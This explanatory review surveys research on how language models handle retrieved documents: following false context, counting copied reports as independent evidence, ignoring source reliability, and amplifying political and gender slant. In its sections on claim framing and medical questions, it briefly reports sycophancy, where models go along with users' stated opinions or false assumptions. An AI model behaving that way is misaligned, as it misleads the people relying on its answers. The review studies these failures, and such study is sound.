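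Models followed a false sentence less often when it came after their own answer. In that case, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Llama 4 Maverick followed it 84.6% of the time on the least popular subjects and 53.8% on the most popular. Telling the models to use their own knowledge reduced the rates to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. The wording of the task therefore strongly affects whether a current model repeats a false document.

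A document's wording also affects whether a model follows it. In a 2021 experiment, models kept their own answers about 47% of the time when researchers swapped one name in an otherwise unchanged passage. In a 2024 experiment with fluent counter-evidence, models followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to clues left by the swap, because the rest of the passage still fits the original person. A carefully written falsehood contains fewer such clues.

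Some facts are harder for a document to correct than others. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that a fact's changeability predicted this resistance better than its popularity did. This is unfortunate for search, because people especially need up-to-date documents for facts that change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect for films and books, whose directors and authors rarely change.

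*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads that promoted the document's answer promoted the remembered answer instead when the conflict between the two changed slightly. So developers can't make a model rely more on documents simply by turning down one part of the network.

### Checking a suggestion and then using it anyway

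A model may adopt a wrong suggestion even when it can identify the suggestion as wrong. Kawada and Kellis tested this with easily checked logic puzzles, much like those of Stav and colleagues. The model judged whether a proposed solution was valid, and in a separate task it tried to solve the puzzle with the same proposal in its prompt.

When they could write out their working, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the invalid proposals. But when asked to solve the puzzle, all twelve gave the invalid proposal as their answer at least 93% of the time. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid proposal in the first task and adopted every one in the second.

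This is probably because most models didn't do the check unless the prompt asked for it. In related science problems, ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens of working, although they were allowed 4,096. Gemma 4 31B was the exception. On circuit and gene-sequence problems, it adopted 93% of wrong suggestions when it had to answer at once, 45% when it worked briefly and 21% when it worked at length.

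These are open models, and larger commercial ones may check more often. Still, the results show that a model that can verify a claim won't necessarily do so. A developer who measures only how well a model judges documents could badly overestimate how well it uses them.

### Three documents or one source

When a search returns several documents that agree, a model also has to work out how much separate evidence they contain. Suppose a model gives a false claim odds of 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. It then reads three documents that support the claim. Taken alone, each document would be three times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one ratio for each document:

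$$\text{new odds} = \frac14 \times \prod_{i=1}^{3}\frac{P(d_i \mid \text{true},\, d_1,\dots,d_{i-1})}{P(d_i \mid \text{false},\, d_1,\dots,d_{i-1})}$$

Each ratio accounts for the documents already read. If the three writers investigated separately, every ratio is 3. If the second and third writers automatically copied the first, their documents would appear whether or not the claim was true, so their ratios are 1.

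| What the model has read | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One document | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| One document and two copies of it | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Two independent documents and one copy | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Three independent documents | 27 to 4 | 87% |

A model that treats the copies as independent reports will be 87% confident in a false claim, when it should consider the claim more likely false than true. It could make this mistake even if it read all three texts perfectly and cited them accurately. The right answer depends on where the writers got the claim, so verifying it requires tracing its origin. A copy can add some evidence if the person republishing it checked the claim first and would have dropped it if it were false.

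*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures the weight of a piece of evidence by how much it changes the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, each independent document in the example should add about 1.10, and each copy should add nothing.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) applies the same principle when grading search agents. The grader traces each cited page to its "evidence root", the original source of its support, and groups pages with the same root. An article that only summarises several outlets' reports has no root of its own.

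### How models respond to copies

Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-duplicate from another outlet for 18.9% of them. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 came from news agencies, 40 from outlets with the same owner and 22 from syndication. Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as paywall notices. The real rate of copying is probably higher, because the search left out most of the archive and so missed many copies. The software also detected none of the test articles that language models had reworded.

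Metales and colleagues then ran an experiment close to the worked example. They showed four models false claims about invented people, which the models could not check against memory. This is how often each model accepted them:

| Evidence | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
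| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| The same, plus a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, plus a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note had almost no effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted a single report, so copies could hardly raise its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, and the note eliminated its errors on identical copies.

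But copies did affect Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was allowed to answer "unsure". It then accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. Rewording a false story takes little effort, especially with a language model, and different wording doesn't show that anyone investigated separately. Even with the note about rewrites, the model accepted more than a third of the claims. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so they were responding to how the evidence looked rather than whether it was right.

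Models don't always add up agreeing messages in this way. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, repeating an identical message had little further effect, and a different message supporting the same answer added less than the first message had. A repeated calculator reading is easier to recognise as a repeat than a story published under three newspaper names, which may explain the difference.

### Repetition against reliability

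Models can also favour a repeated claim over one from a better source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting tables of facts about fictional people, places and organisations. Each table named an invented source. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers.

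Schuster and colleagues then showed the models the same social media user's table twice, against a single table from a government agency. All 13 models now favoured the social media version, although the repeated table added no information or new source. The average shift was 30 points of probability, and it rose only to 34 points when the two identical tables came from different users. When one table named both users, the shift was 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's table. Repetition therefore affected the models more than the number of users did, whereas a provenance check should give more weight to the number of users.

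Instructing the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually didn't restore their original preferences. The models chose between fixed answers without reasoning first, so the results are weak evidence about how reasoning models would respond. The made-up facts were also designed to be equally plausible, whereas in real use a model could sometimes reject a repeated claim because it conflicts with what it learned in training.

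### The SMeL Test

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models act on differences in source quality that are obvious to most readers. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the styles of seven sources. The reliable ones were *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The less reliable ones were Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction and rambling conspiracy texts with no known author.

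The prompts labelled each document with its supposed source, told the models to ignore untrustworthy ones and set one of three tasks:

- **Ignoring a dubious source:** only an unreliable document contains the answer, so the model should decline to answer.
- **Resolving a contradiction:** a reliable and an unreliable document give different answers, and the model should follow the reliable one.
- **Filtering:** the model should write a factual summary without using anything that appears only in the unreliable document.

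These are the failure rates for two of the unreliable sources. In the last two tasks, the reliable source is *Britannica*:

| Task and unreliable source | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring: fan fiction | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Ignoring: unattributed text | 99.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Contradiction: fan fiction | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
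| Contradiction: unattributed text | 11.2% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Filtering: fan fiction | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |
| Filtering: unattributed text | 20.5% | 8.0% | 26.8% | 42.2% |

OpenAI's reasoning models o4-mini and o3 nearly always chose *Britannica* when it contradicted fan fiction, so they could evidently tell the sources apart. But when the fan fiction was the only document with an answer, they almost always repeated it instead of declining to answer. The test counts any answer in this second case as a failure, which may be too strict if the model also warns the reader about the source.

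Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do better on all three tasks, but the summaries don't clearly support this. o3 included material from fan fiction and unattributed texts more often than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than both, but it also made mistakes. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and needs caution, then included in its summary a grant programme that existed only in the story.

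All the models could identify the better source when asked directly. With logic puzzles, Kawada and Kellis found the same gap between judging and using. The synthetic documents probably made judging easier than it would be in practice. On real news articles from Reuters and unreliable sites, with an invented detail added to each, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 24% of contradictions, compared with 9% on the synthetic ones. Many of these failures were refusals to choose rather than false answers.

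Models also answer too readily when none of their documents contains the answer. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) told models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. GPT-4o-mini gave a false answer to 54% of these questions on one dataset, and a small Llama 2 model did so on 96%.

Reliable documents can still contradict each other. One of Park and Lee's questions is how many countries belong to OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. One retrieved document gives 14 members as of May 2017, and another gives 15 as of June 2018. Both can be right, so choosing between them requires checking the dates rather than the publishers' reputations.

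### Who makes the claim, and how it sounds

Real sources are harder to rank than an encyclopedia and a fan-fiction site. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much a claim's source affected models' beliefs. Changes in belief followed the source's popularity slightly more closely than its reliability, but both correlations were close to zero (0.07 and 0.03). When the models first rated each source's reliability, their ratings agreed moderately with reference ratings (a correlation of 0.41), and their beliefs then followed their own ratings (0.46) much more closely than the reference ones (0.09). Some of the failure therefore comes from models misjudging sources, which asking them to think about reliability can't fully correct.

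Models may also trust the person asking more than the documents. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, put one version of a passage in the user's question and a conflicting version in a retrieved document. In their example, a user mentions hearing that Steve Jobs ran OpenAI, a retrieved page names Sam Altman, and the model answers "Jobs". All six models tested were more likely to be wrong when the error came from the user than when it came from the document, up to three times as likely. They call this "authority bias", though the user in these tests had no special expertise.

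Kawada and Kellis found the reverse in arithmetic, where all nine models accepted more wrong answers from a software tool than from a user. A user could gain some of the tool's advantage by writing "my calculator showed" instead of "I believe the answer is". These results don't support a general rule that models trust humans most, and they show why a model shouldn't rely on a document's description of its own source, since anyone who can write the text can also write that description.

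A model may be swayed more by a document's relevance to the question than by how well it is written. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that a paragraph's similarity to the question predicted whether it persuaded the model, for every model except GPT-4. Readability and variety of vocabulary did not predict persuasiveness. If this still holds, a model could favor a poorly sourced page that closely matches a common question over a more reliable page that answers it less directly.

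Style can still affect credibility when it fits or clashes with the speaker. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) attributed empty statements, in either New Age language or physics vocabulary, to a scientist or a spiritual leader. People found the scientist more credible even on the New Age statements, but models favoured the spiritual leader on those statements in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format. The models rated the spiritual leader much lower for using physics vocabulary. They seem to have judged whether the language suited the speaker, which is weak evidence of whether a statement is true.

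### The language of the question

The language a person uses also affects which sources reach the answer. For *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025) created 170 documents about a fictional festival and a fictional war, in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. Different versions contained different facts or took different sides in the war. When the researchers searched the collection in one of these languages, 68% of the top ten results were in that language.

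The models showed the same preference when writing answers from documents in two languages. If neither document was in the language of the question, they favoured languages with a lot of text online, such as English. A person asking in Hindi about the war could therefore get one side's account without knowing that the other existed. The preference applied to opinions as well as facts, so checking individual claims would not always reveal it.

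Memory can strengthen the effect. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) found that a model tends to draw on what it learned in the language of the question, which then influences its choice between conflicting documents. In Waight and colleagues' audits, models gave more favourable descriptions of governments that control the press when answering in the national language. A search in that language could return documents with the same slant, so the model's memory and the documents would agree without being independent.

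### What the newest models still get wrong

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the most recent models shown to follow a document that contradicts their memory, and the gap between checking a document and using it appears in open models as recent as Gemma 4. The evidence on copied reports and source quality is older, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 among the strongest models tested. The preference for the user's version has been shown only in small or early models, and the language results come from models available in 2024. Newer systems may or may not have improved on these results.

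*WildSEEK* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on information-seeking questions, with and without a search tool. Search did not meaningfully improve the factual accuracy of their answers. GPT-5.4 retrieved the largest share of highly credible sources and Gemini 3.1 the smallest, and the difference was greater on simple factual questions than on analytical ones. Two people who ask different chatbots the same question may therefore get answers based on sources of different quality, even if both models weigh what they read equally well.

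## When does an answer carry more bias than its sources?

A model that accepts a slanted document usually passes some of the slant on to the reader. Critics often make the stronger claim that chatbots amplify bias, meaning that their answers are more slanted than the sources. Whether this is true can depend on what we compare the answers with.

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave four small open models questions with two acceptable answers. The political questions offered a left-leaning and a right-leaning view, for example on the effects of animal farming. The gender questions offered a man and a woman who both fitted a description, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for an influential philosopher. This is how often the documents and two of the models favoured the left-leaning view or the man (the percentages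 convert the paper's scores, which run from −1 to 1):

| | Left-leaning view | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document collection | 50% | 75% |
| Top-ranked document | 56% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B without documents | 86% | 54% |
| Llama with the top-ranked document | 65% | 90% |
| Llama with five documents | 63% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B without documents | 90% | 63% |
| Qwen with the top-ranked document | 66% | 90% |
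| Qwen with five documents | 71% | 74% |

On the political questions, retrieval made Llama much less one-sided (from 86% to 65%), but its answers still leaned further left than the retrieved documents (65% against 56%). A paper could report this result as reduced bias or as amplification, depending on the baseline. Only the comparison with the sources is relevant to the critics' claim, and researchers need to make it at each step of a search-based answer, because one step can add slant that the next removes.

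### The question and the search query

A user's leading question can introduce a slant before the system reads any documents. If the documents stay the same but the question makes the answer more slanted than they are, the extra slant came from the user.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how strongly users' opinions sway models, using 42,000 factual questions and 21 ways of phrasing an opinion. All 14 models were susceptible, whatever their size. Opinions worded to include the model ("we think") had the most effect, and opinions credited to another AI had the least. The questions needed no documents, so the results show that a user can introduce an error but not how far good documents would prevent it.

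Medical questions often contain a mistaken assumption. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), a study of how patients phrase their questions, cites research from 2025 in which leading models corrected false assumptions about cancer less than half the time. An answer that accepts such an assumption can be less accurate than any of its sources, because the mistake may appear only in the question.

The wording of a question also affects which documents the search returns. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles for each story. They had a language model write 3,723 pairs of questions. Each pair covered the same aspect of the same story, but one question sounded left-leaning and the other right-leaning. In one pair about a $10.10 minimum wage,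 one question is about how it would benefit low-income workers and the other is about what it would cost small businesses.

All six search methods returned more articles from the asker's own side, in both the top 5 results and the top 100. The same happened with about 2,500 real questions from Reddit. Because the collection was balanced, the search itself added the difference in slant between the two askers' results. For each asker this is amplification in the strict sense, although Tang and colleagues measured the retrieved articles, not the answers a model would write from them. Some of the difference may be reasonable, since an article about job losses is a good match for a question about job losses.

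A person's writing can change more than slant. The same search methods ranked the correct doctor's reply lower for health questions in African American Language than in White Mainstream English, even when the content was the same.

Many systems have a model rewrite the question before searching, which can remove some distortions. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied four preferences in search software: for documents that are short, that repeat the question's exact words, that give the answer early, or that mention a name many times. They used pairs of documents that both contained the answer and differed in only one of these features. Simple rewriting cut the average strength of the preferences by 54%, but it failed when one document combined several of the features. In another common method, the model writes an imaginary answer and the system searches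 for documents that resemble it. This weakened the preference for short documents but slightly strengthened the preference for early answers.

These habits concern form rather than politics. Rewriting a leading question in neutral words might reduce the lean that Tang and colleagues found, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Which documents come first

The gender results in the first table show that the search ranking added to the bias already in the collection. The collection was 75% male, but the top-ranked biography was of a man 90% of the time. Llama chose the man 54% of the time without documents but 90% of the time after reading the top result, so its answers reproduced the search's bias almost exactly.

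Testing the model alone would have missed this, because Mistral 7B refused to answer any of the gender questions without documents and so showed no preference. With one document, it refused about 1% of them and chose the man in 89%.

To measure how the documents affect the answer, Zhao and colleagues controlled which kind of document appeared in each position and fitted a formula to the results:

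$$R = \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_p + L$$

Here $R$ is the lean of the answers, $E_p$ is the average lean of the documents in position $p$, and both run from −1 to 1. The weight $w_p$ is how much that position matters, and $L$ is the lean that remains when the documents are balanced. On political questions, the formula explained 90% to 99% of the variation in the answers' lean for combinations of documents that the researchers had held back. The lowest figure was 40%, for Gemma 2 9B with five documents on gender questions, possibly because Gemma refused so many of them.

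Under the formula, an answer can be more slanted than its sources in two ways. If every position has the same lean $E$, the answer's lean is $E\sum w_p + L$. When $L$ is zero, this exceeds $E$ only if the weights add up to more than 1. When the documents are balanced, any nonzero $L$ makes the answer more slanted than they are.

$L$ can't simply be the model's lean without documents, although the paper describes it that way. Llama's political score without documents was −0.72. The documents also leaned slightly left, so adding their effect would give a score below −0.72, but the measured score with them was −0.30. Reading documents evidently displaces much of the model's own lean.

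Order alone can also produce a slant. Suppose a model reads two documents that lean in opposite directions, +1 and −1, with weights of 0.5 for the first position and 0.3 for the second, and $L$ is zero. The answer leans +0.2 in one order and −0.2 in the other, although the sources are balanced. On political questions, Llama and Gemma gave the most weight to the documents at the start, while Qwen weighted documents more evenly. On gender questions, Qwen gave more weight to later documents. An ordering rule that balances one model's answers could therefore bias another's.

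Zhao and colleagues use the formula in FARO, a method that chooses and orders documents to maximize relevance while keeping the predicted lean within 0.1 of zero. FARO substantially reduced the lean of the answers in most settings. But it balances the average over a set of questions, so individual answers can still be one-sided. It also targets an even split, which would be a mistake for a question such as whether vaccines cause autism.

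### Stereotyped documents

In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala tested whether documents containing stereotypes lead models to give stereotyped answers. One of their questions describes a man and a woman who were both late for a board meeting, then asks which was the secretary. The right answer is "unknown", because the description doesn't contain enough information to tell.

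Before answering, the model received ten sentences from a collection of 66,695. The collection pairs stereotypes with their reversals, so a sentence claiming that women can't drive has a partner claiming that men can't. The researchers also tried using only the stereotypes or only the reversals. In this selection of their results, zero means no bias, and a positive score means that the answers lean towards the group with the social advantage:

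| | No documents | Stereotypes only | Both kinds | Reversals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, gender | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5, race | 10.0 | 25.0 | 16.6 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5, age | 41.8 | 32.6 | 29.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, gender | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, age | 31.3 | 27.7 | 19.7 | 9.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stereotyped documents amplify every type of bias. If amplification means more bias than the model shows without documents, the gender and race results support this, but the age results do not, because both models' scores fell. The higher scores also do not show that the answers were more biased than the documents. GPT-3.5's gender score rose only to 14.5 in the second column, where all ten sentences stated a stereotype.

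The collection that mixes stereotypes with reversals is a better test, because the two should roughly cancel out. GPT-3.5's gender bias score with this collection was 11.3, about twice its score without documents. So the answers were more biased than the collection. The model may have added the bias, or the search may have picked more stereotypes than reversals.

Retrieving more documents did not always increase the bias. The search ranks sentences by relevance, so each additional one tends to have less to do with the question. A sentence about women and secretaries bears directly on the board meeting, but one further down the list might be about women drivers. That sentence adds another stereotype to the input but provides little basis for choosing either answer.

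### Condensing many facts into few

Even when a system retrieves a balanced set of articles, its answer has to leave out much of what they contain. PoliFrameQA, a benchmark by Lai and colleagues, measures what this selection does to political slant. It has 1,907 questions, each with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning news article that could answer it alone. (Centrist articles can be slanted too.)

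To list what the articles offered, GPT-4o-mini answered each question three times, using one article each time. Software then split these reference answers into about 71,400 short statements, called atomic facts, and sorted them:

- About 47,000 facts are shared, meaning that more than one side's reference answer expresses them.
- About 19,200 come from one side and are neutral.
- About 5,200 come from one side and are biased, meaning that their selection or emphasis could sway a reader.

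All the human annotators judged "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy" biased and none judged "Netanyahu is 70 years old" biased, but many cases were less clear. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, one annotator agreed with the majority of the others at about 0.35. The software that labelled the full dataset agreed with the annotators' majority at 0.45.

The model under test reads all three articles and writes one answer, which the researchers score in three ways:

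- **Coverage** is the share of the unbiased facts that appear in the answer, after removing duplicates.
- **BiasRatio** is the number of biased facts from the reference answers that appear in the answer, divided by the total number of facts in the answer.
- **SBias** is the share of one side's biased facts that appear in the answer, calculated separately for left, right and centre.

On the full set of questions, models that included more information also tended to include more bias. GPT-4o-mini had the highest Coverage (58.7%) and the highest BiasRatio (11.3%), while Llama 2 7B was lowest on both (47.6% and 7.6%). GPT-4o-mini had also written the reference answers, so Lai and colleagues left it out of their rankings.

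The other four models repeated the right's biased facts 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points more often than the centre's. Lai and colleagues call this selective amplification, but each model's 95% confidence interval includes zero. When they generated new answers to 100 of the questions, the difference changed direction between runs for two of the three models they retested. The study therefore gives little evidence that these models favour one political side's biased facts.

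### Testing the word "amplify"

Lai and colleagues also tested eight open models of different ages and sizes on 500 of the questions. No open model in the study has more than 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o-mini, so the results may not apply to the largest current systems. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias: left | SBias: right | SBias: centre |
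|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 54.0 | 10.0 | 59.8 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.7 | 11.5 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37.3 | 9.0 | 54.3 | 61.7 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.8 | 10.0 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.0 | 10.0 | 50.8 | 63.5 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.7 | 7.9 | 51.2 | 57.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 45.7 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.9 | 12.0 | 46.3 | 53.9 | 50.5 |

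Biased facts make up about 7% of the 71,400 facts and 8% to 12% of the facts in these answers. This difference doesn't by itself show that the answers amplify bias, because the 71,400 include each shared fact two or three times, once for every side that expressed it, while an answer normally states it once. If every shared fact came from exactly two sides, there would be about 47,900 different facts, 10.8% of them biased. If every shared fact came from all three, there would be about 40,100, 12.9% of them biased. By this estimate, which is not Lai and colleagues' own, the answers are about as biased as their sources or slightly less so.

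The estimate can't rule out amplification. BiasRatio divides by every fact in the answer, including those that match nothing in the reference answers, which lowers the ratio. It also doesn't count any biased statement the model added itself. Both percentages depend on the labelling software's threshold for bias, and a slightly lower threshold would add 1,731 biased facts, a third more. The baseline comes from GPT-4o-mini's summaries of the articles, so it already contains any slant GPT-4o-mini added.

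Comparing SBias with Coverage avoids the problem of unmatched facts. A model that picked facts without regard to bias should include about the same share of both kinds, but all eight models included a larger share of the biased ones. Qwen3 32B included 35% of the unbiased facts and 51% to 65% of the biased ones. This suggests amplification, though part of the gap may come from how the measures treat duplicates. Coverage counts a repeated fact once, and the facts that sources repeat are probably the most likely to appear in an answer, so removing the repeats lowers Coverage. SBias does not correct for repeats. On the full set of questions, however, TxGemma 9B showed the reverse pattern, including 54% of the unbiased facts and 49% to 51% of the biased ones.

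Duplicates can't explain differences between models, because the list of facts is the same for every model. From Qwen2 7B to Qwen3 8B, Coverage fell by 16 points while SBias barely changed on average. Lai and colleagues suggest that newer models paraphrase more, which makes their facts harder to match, but that should affect biased facts too. Between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of fact fell by similar amounts, so the change in Qwen may not be a general trend.

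Larger models repeated more of the biased facts. SBias rose by 3 to 12.5 points for every side when Qwen2.5 went from 7 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 from 8 to 70 billion. Coverage changed by 2 points or less. Each SBias figure has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so several of these increases could be due to chance, but all six are in the same direction.

### Attempts to remove the slant

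Lai and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the bias in Llama 2 7B or Qwen2 7B. Two changed the prompt, one by adding a short instruction to be neutral and the other by explaining left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reporting and asking for balance. The remaining two trained the model on pairs of answers graded for bias.

The prompts lowered BiasRatio by about 1 point for Llama and 3 points for Qwen. They also lowered Coverage, by only 1 point for Llama but by about 10 for Qwen. Explaining the three kinds of reporting to Qwen was the only method that reduced SBias for every side, by 2 to 5 points.

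Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the training methods, had a much larger effect. It cut BiasRatio to between 2% and 3% in both models, but Coverage fell from 45% to 23% in Llama and from 54% to 21% in Qwen. Lai and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by making the model say less.

The DPO results are hard to reconcile. SBias rose for every side, so the answers apparently repeated more of the biased facts while containing fewer facts overall. That should have raised BiasRatio, but it fell by about two-thirds or more. Shorter answers wouldn't explain the drop unless the biased facts were the ones removed. Whatever happened to the bias, DPO is a poor remedy because Llama lost about half of the unbiased information and Qwen lost more than half.

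Adding another source helped more than some of these methods. When the researchers included one extra passage from an ordinary web search, BiasRatio fell by about 1 point in both models and SBias fell for every side. Llama's Coverage stayed about the same, and Qwen's fell by 4 points. Material from the extra passage probably took up space in the answer that biased facts would otherwise have filled.

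### From a majority to unanimity

Condensing sources can also exaggerate how much they agree. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) gave models ten web pages about questions such as which restaurants are best, then collected ten answers to each question. A particular name generally appeared in more of the answers than the pages, and the number of answers mentioning it levelled off once about five of the ten pages did. This amplifies popularity rather than political slant.

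The way a model picks its words could have a similar effect. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it prefers the most probable token. If $p_i$ is the original probability of token $i$, a temperature of $T$ changes it to

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives one version of a story a probability of 80% and another 20%. At a temperature of 1, those probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, they become 94% and 6%, and at 0.1 the second version almost disappears. We might therefore expect low temperatures to exaggerate whichever slant is more common in the sources.

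In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) tested temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Their documents were research articles about COVID-19 treatments. Some promoted drugs that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and others followed the scientific mainstream. The system gave texts from one side at a time to four models, and the researchers measured how closely the answers resembled that side's writing.

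Retrieval made the answers more similar to the slanted texts. Similarity was generally lowest at a temperature of 0.1, the opposite of what the simple calculation suggests, but the differences were small. On one measure, Qwen2.5's scores stayed between 0.85 and 0.864 at every temperature. The prompt had a larger effect than temperature, but the prompt that raised similarity the most described the ideology and told the model to reflect it.

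The study can't show whether the models amplified the slant. An exact copy of a slanted text would get a perfect similarity score of 1, so an answer more extreme than its source would score lower than the copy. Two texts about the same drug also share many words, even when their recommendations differ. Salari and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measures may not be enough without human judgement.

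### Losing track of who said it

An answer can include the same facts as its source and still amplify bias by stating a claim with more certainty than the source did. If "the company blames its supplier" becomes "the supplier caused it", the claim appears settled, and the wording no longer shows that it came from a party with an interest in the matter.

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested how language models handle journalists' questions about a set of documents. The models rarely invented facts or numbers, but they turned attributed opinions into general statements. For example, they presented a senator's view of the dangers of TikTok, given at a hearing, as undisputed. Journalists couldn't judge whether to trust the speaker, because the answer didn't name one.

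*Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives an example in which an answer also leaves out one side of a dispute. In one of several articles about a drug recall, the company said that an impurity came from an outside supplier of solvent. In another, investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. A language model's summary linked the impurity to the supplier and omitted the investigators' finding, so a reader would not know that the sources disagreed about who was responsible.

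These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. PoliFrameQA would mostly miss it. Under its labelling instructions, a quotation is not biased merely because the speaker is, and a fact keeps the label it had in the source. An answer that turned a quoted accusation into a plain statement could therefore still count as neutral.

### Answers that become sources

People publish text that chatbots write, and search engines find it. At this step, amplification could mean that AI-written pages make up a larger share of search results than of the web, or that each round of answers is more biased than the one before.

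Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured the first of these. They collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then had a small GPT-5 model combine those pages into new articles designed to rank well. They added up to 20 of these articles per question and ranked everything with either BM25, a standard keyword method, or a language model:

| AI-written share of all documents | BM25: share of top ten | BM25: share of citations | Language model: share of top ten | Language model: share of citations |
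|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 56% | 45% | 53% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 76% | 79% |
| 67% | 81% | 87% | 80% | 82% |

The share of AI-written text grew when the software ranked the documents, and again when the model chose which to cite. The accuracy of the answers stayed between 67% and 71%. The AI-written articles were more likely than the original pages to contain the correct answer (67% against 52%), so ranking them higher was partly justified. But the system lost independent evidence, because every new article rearranged the same ten pages.

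Yu and colleagues also tested deliberately misleading articles, in which a model had replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. Ranking reduced this kind of pollution. The articles made up 67% of the documents but only 19% of BM25's top ten, almost none of the language model's top ten, and at most 0.5% of citations.

Whether search software generally ranks AI-written text above human writing depends on how the software works. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews evidence that dense retrievers, which compare meaning rather than words, can rank AI-written passages above human ones that say the same thing. According to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), keyword methods such as BM25 have tended to rank human writing higher, but they rank AI-written documents higher when a language model has reworded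 the query. Many chatbots reword queries before searching. Yu and colleagues' articles also contained keywords chosen to rank well, which may explain why BM25 favoured them.

AI-written sources are already common. Druck and Smith, of the marketing firm Graphite, ran an AI detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions. It classified 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Many of the questions asked for the best product or business, and the June share was 46% for these and 28% for other questions.

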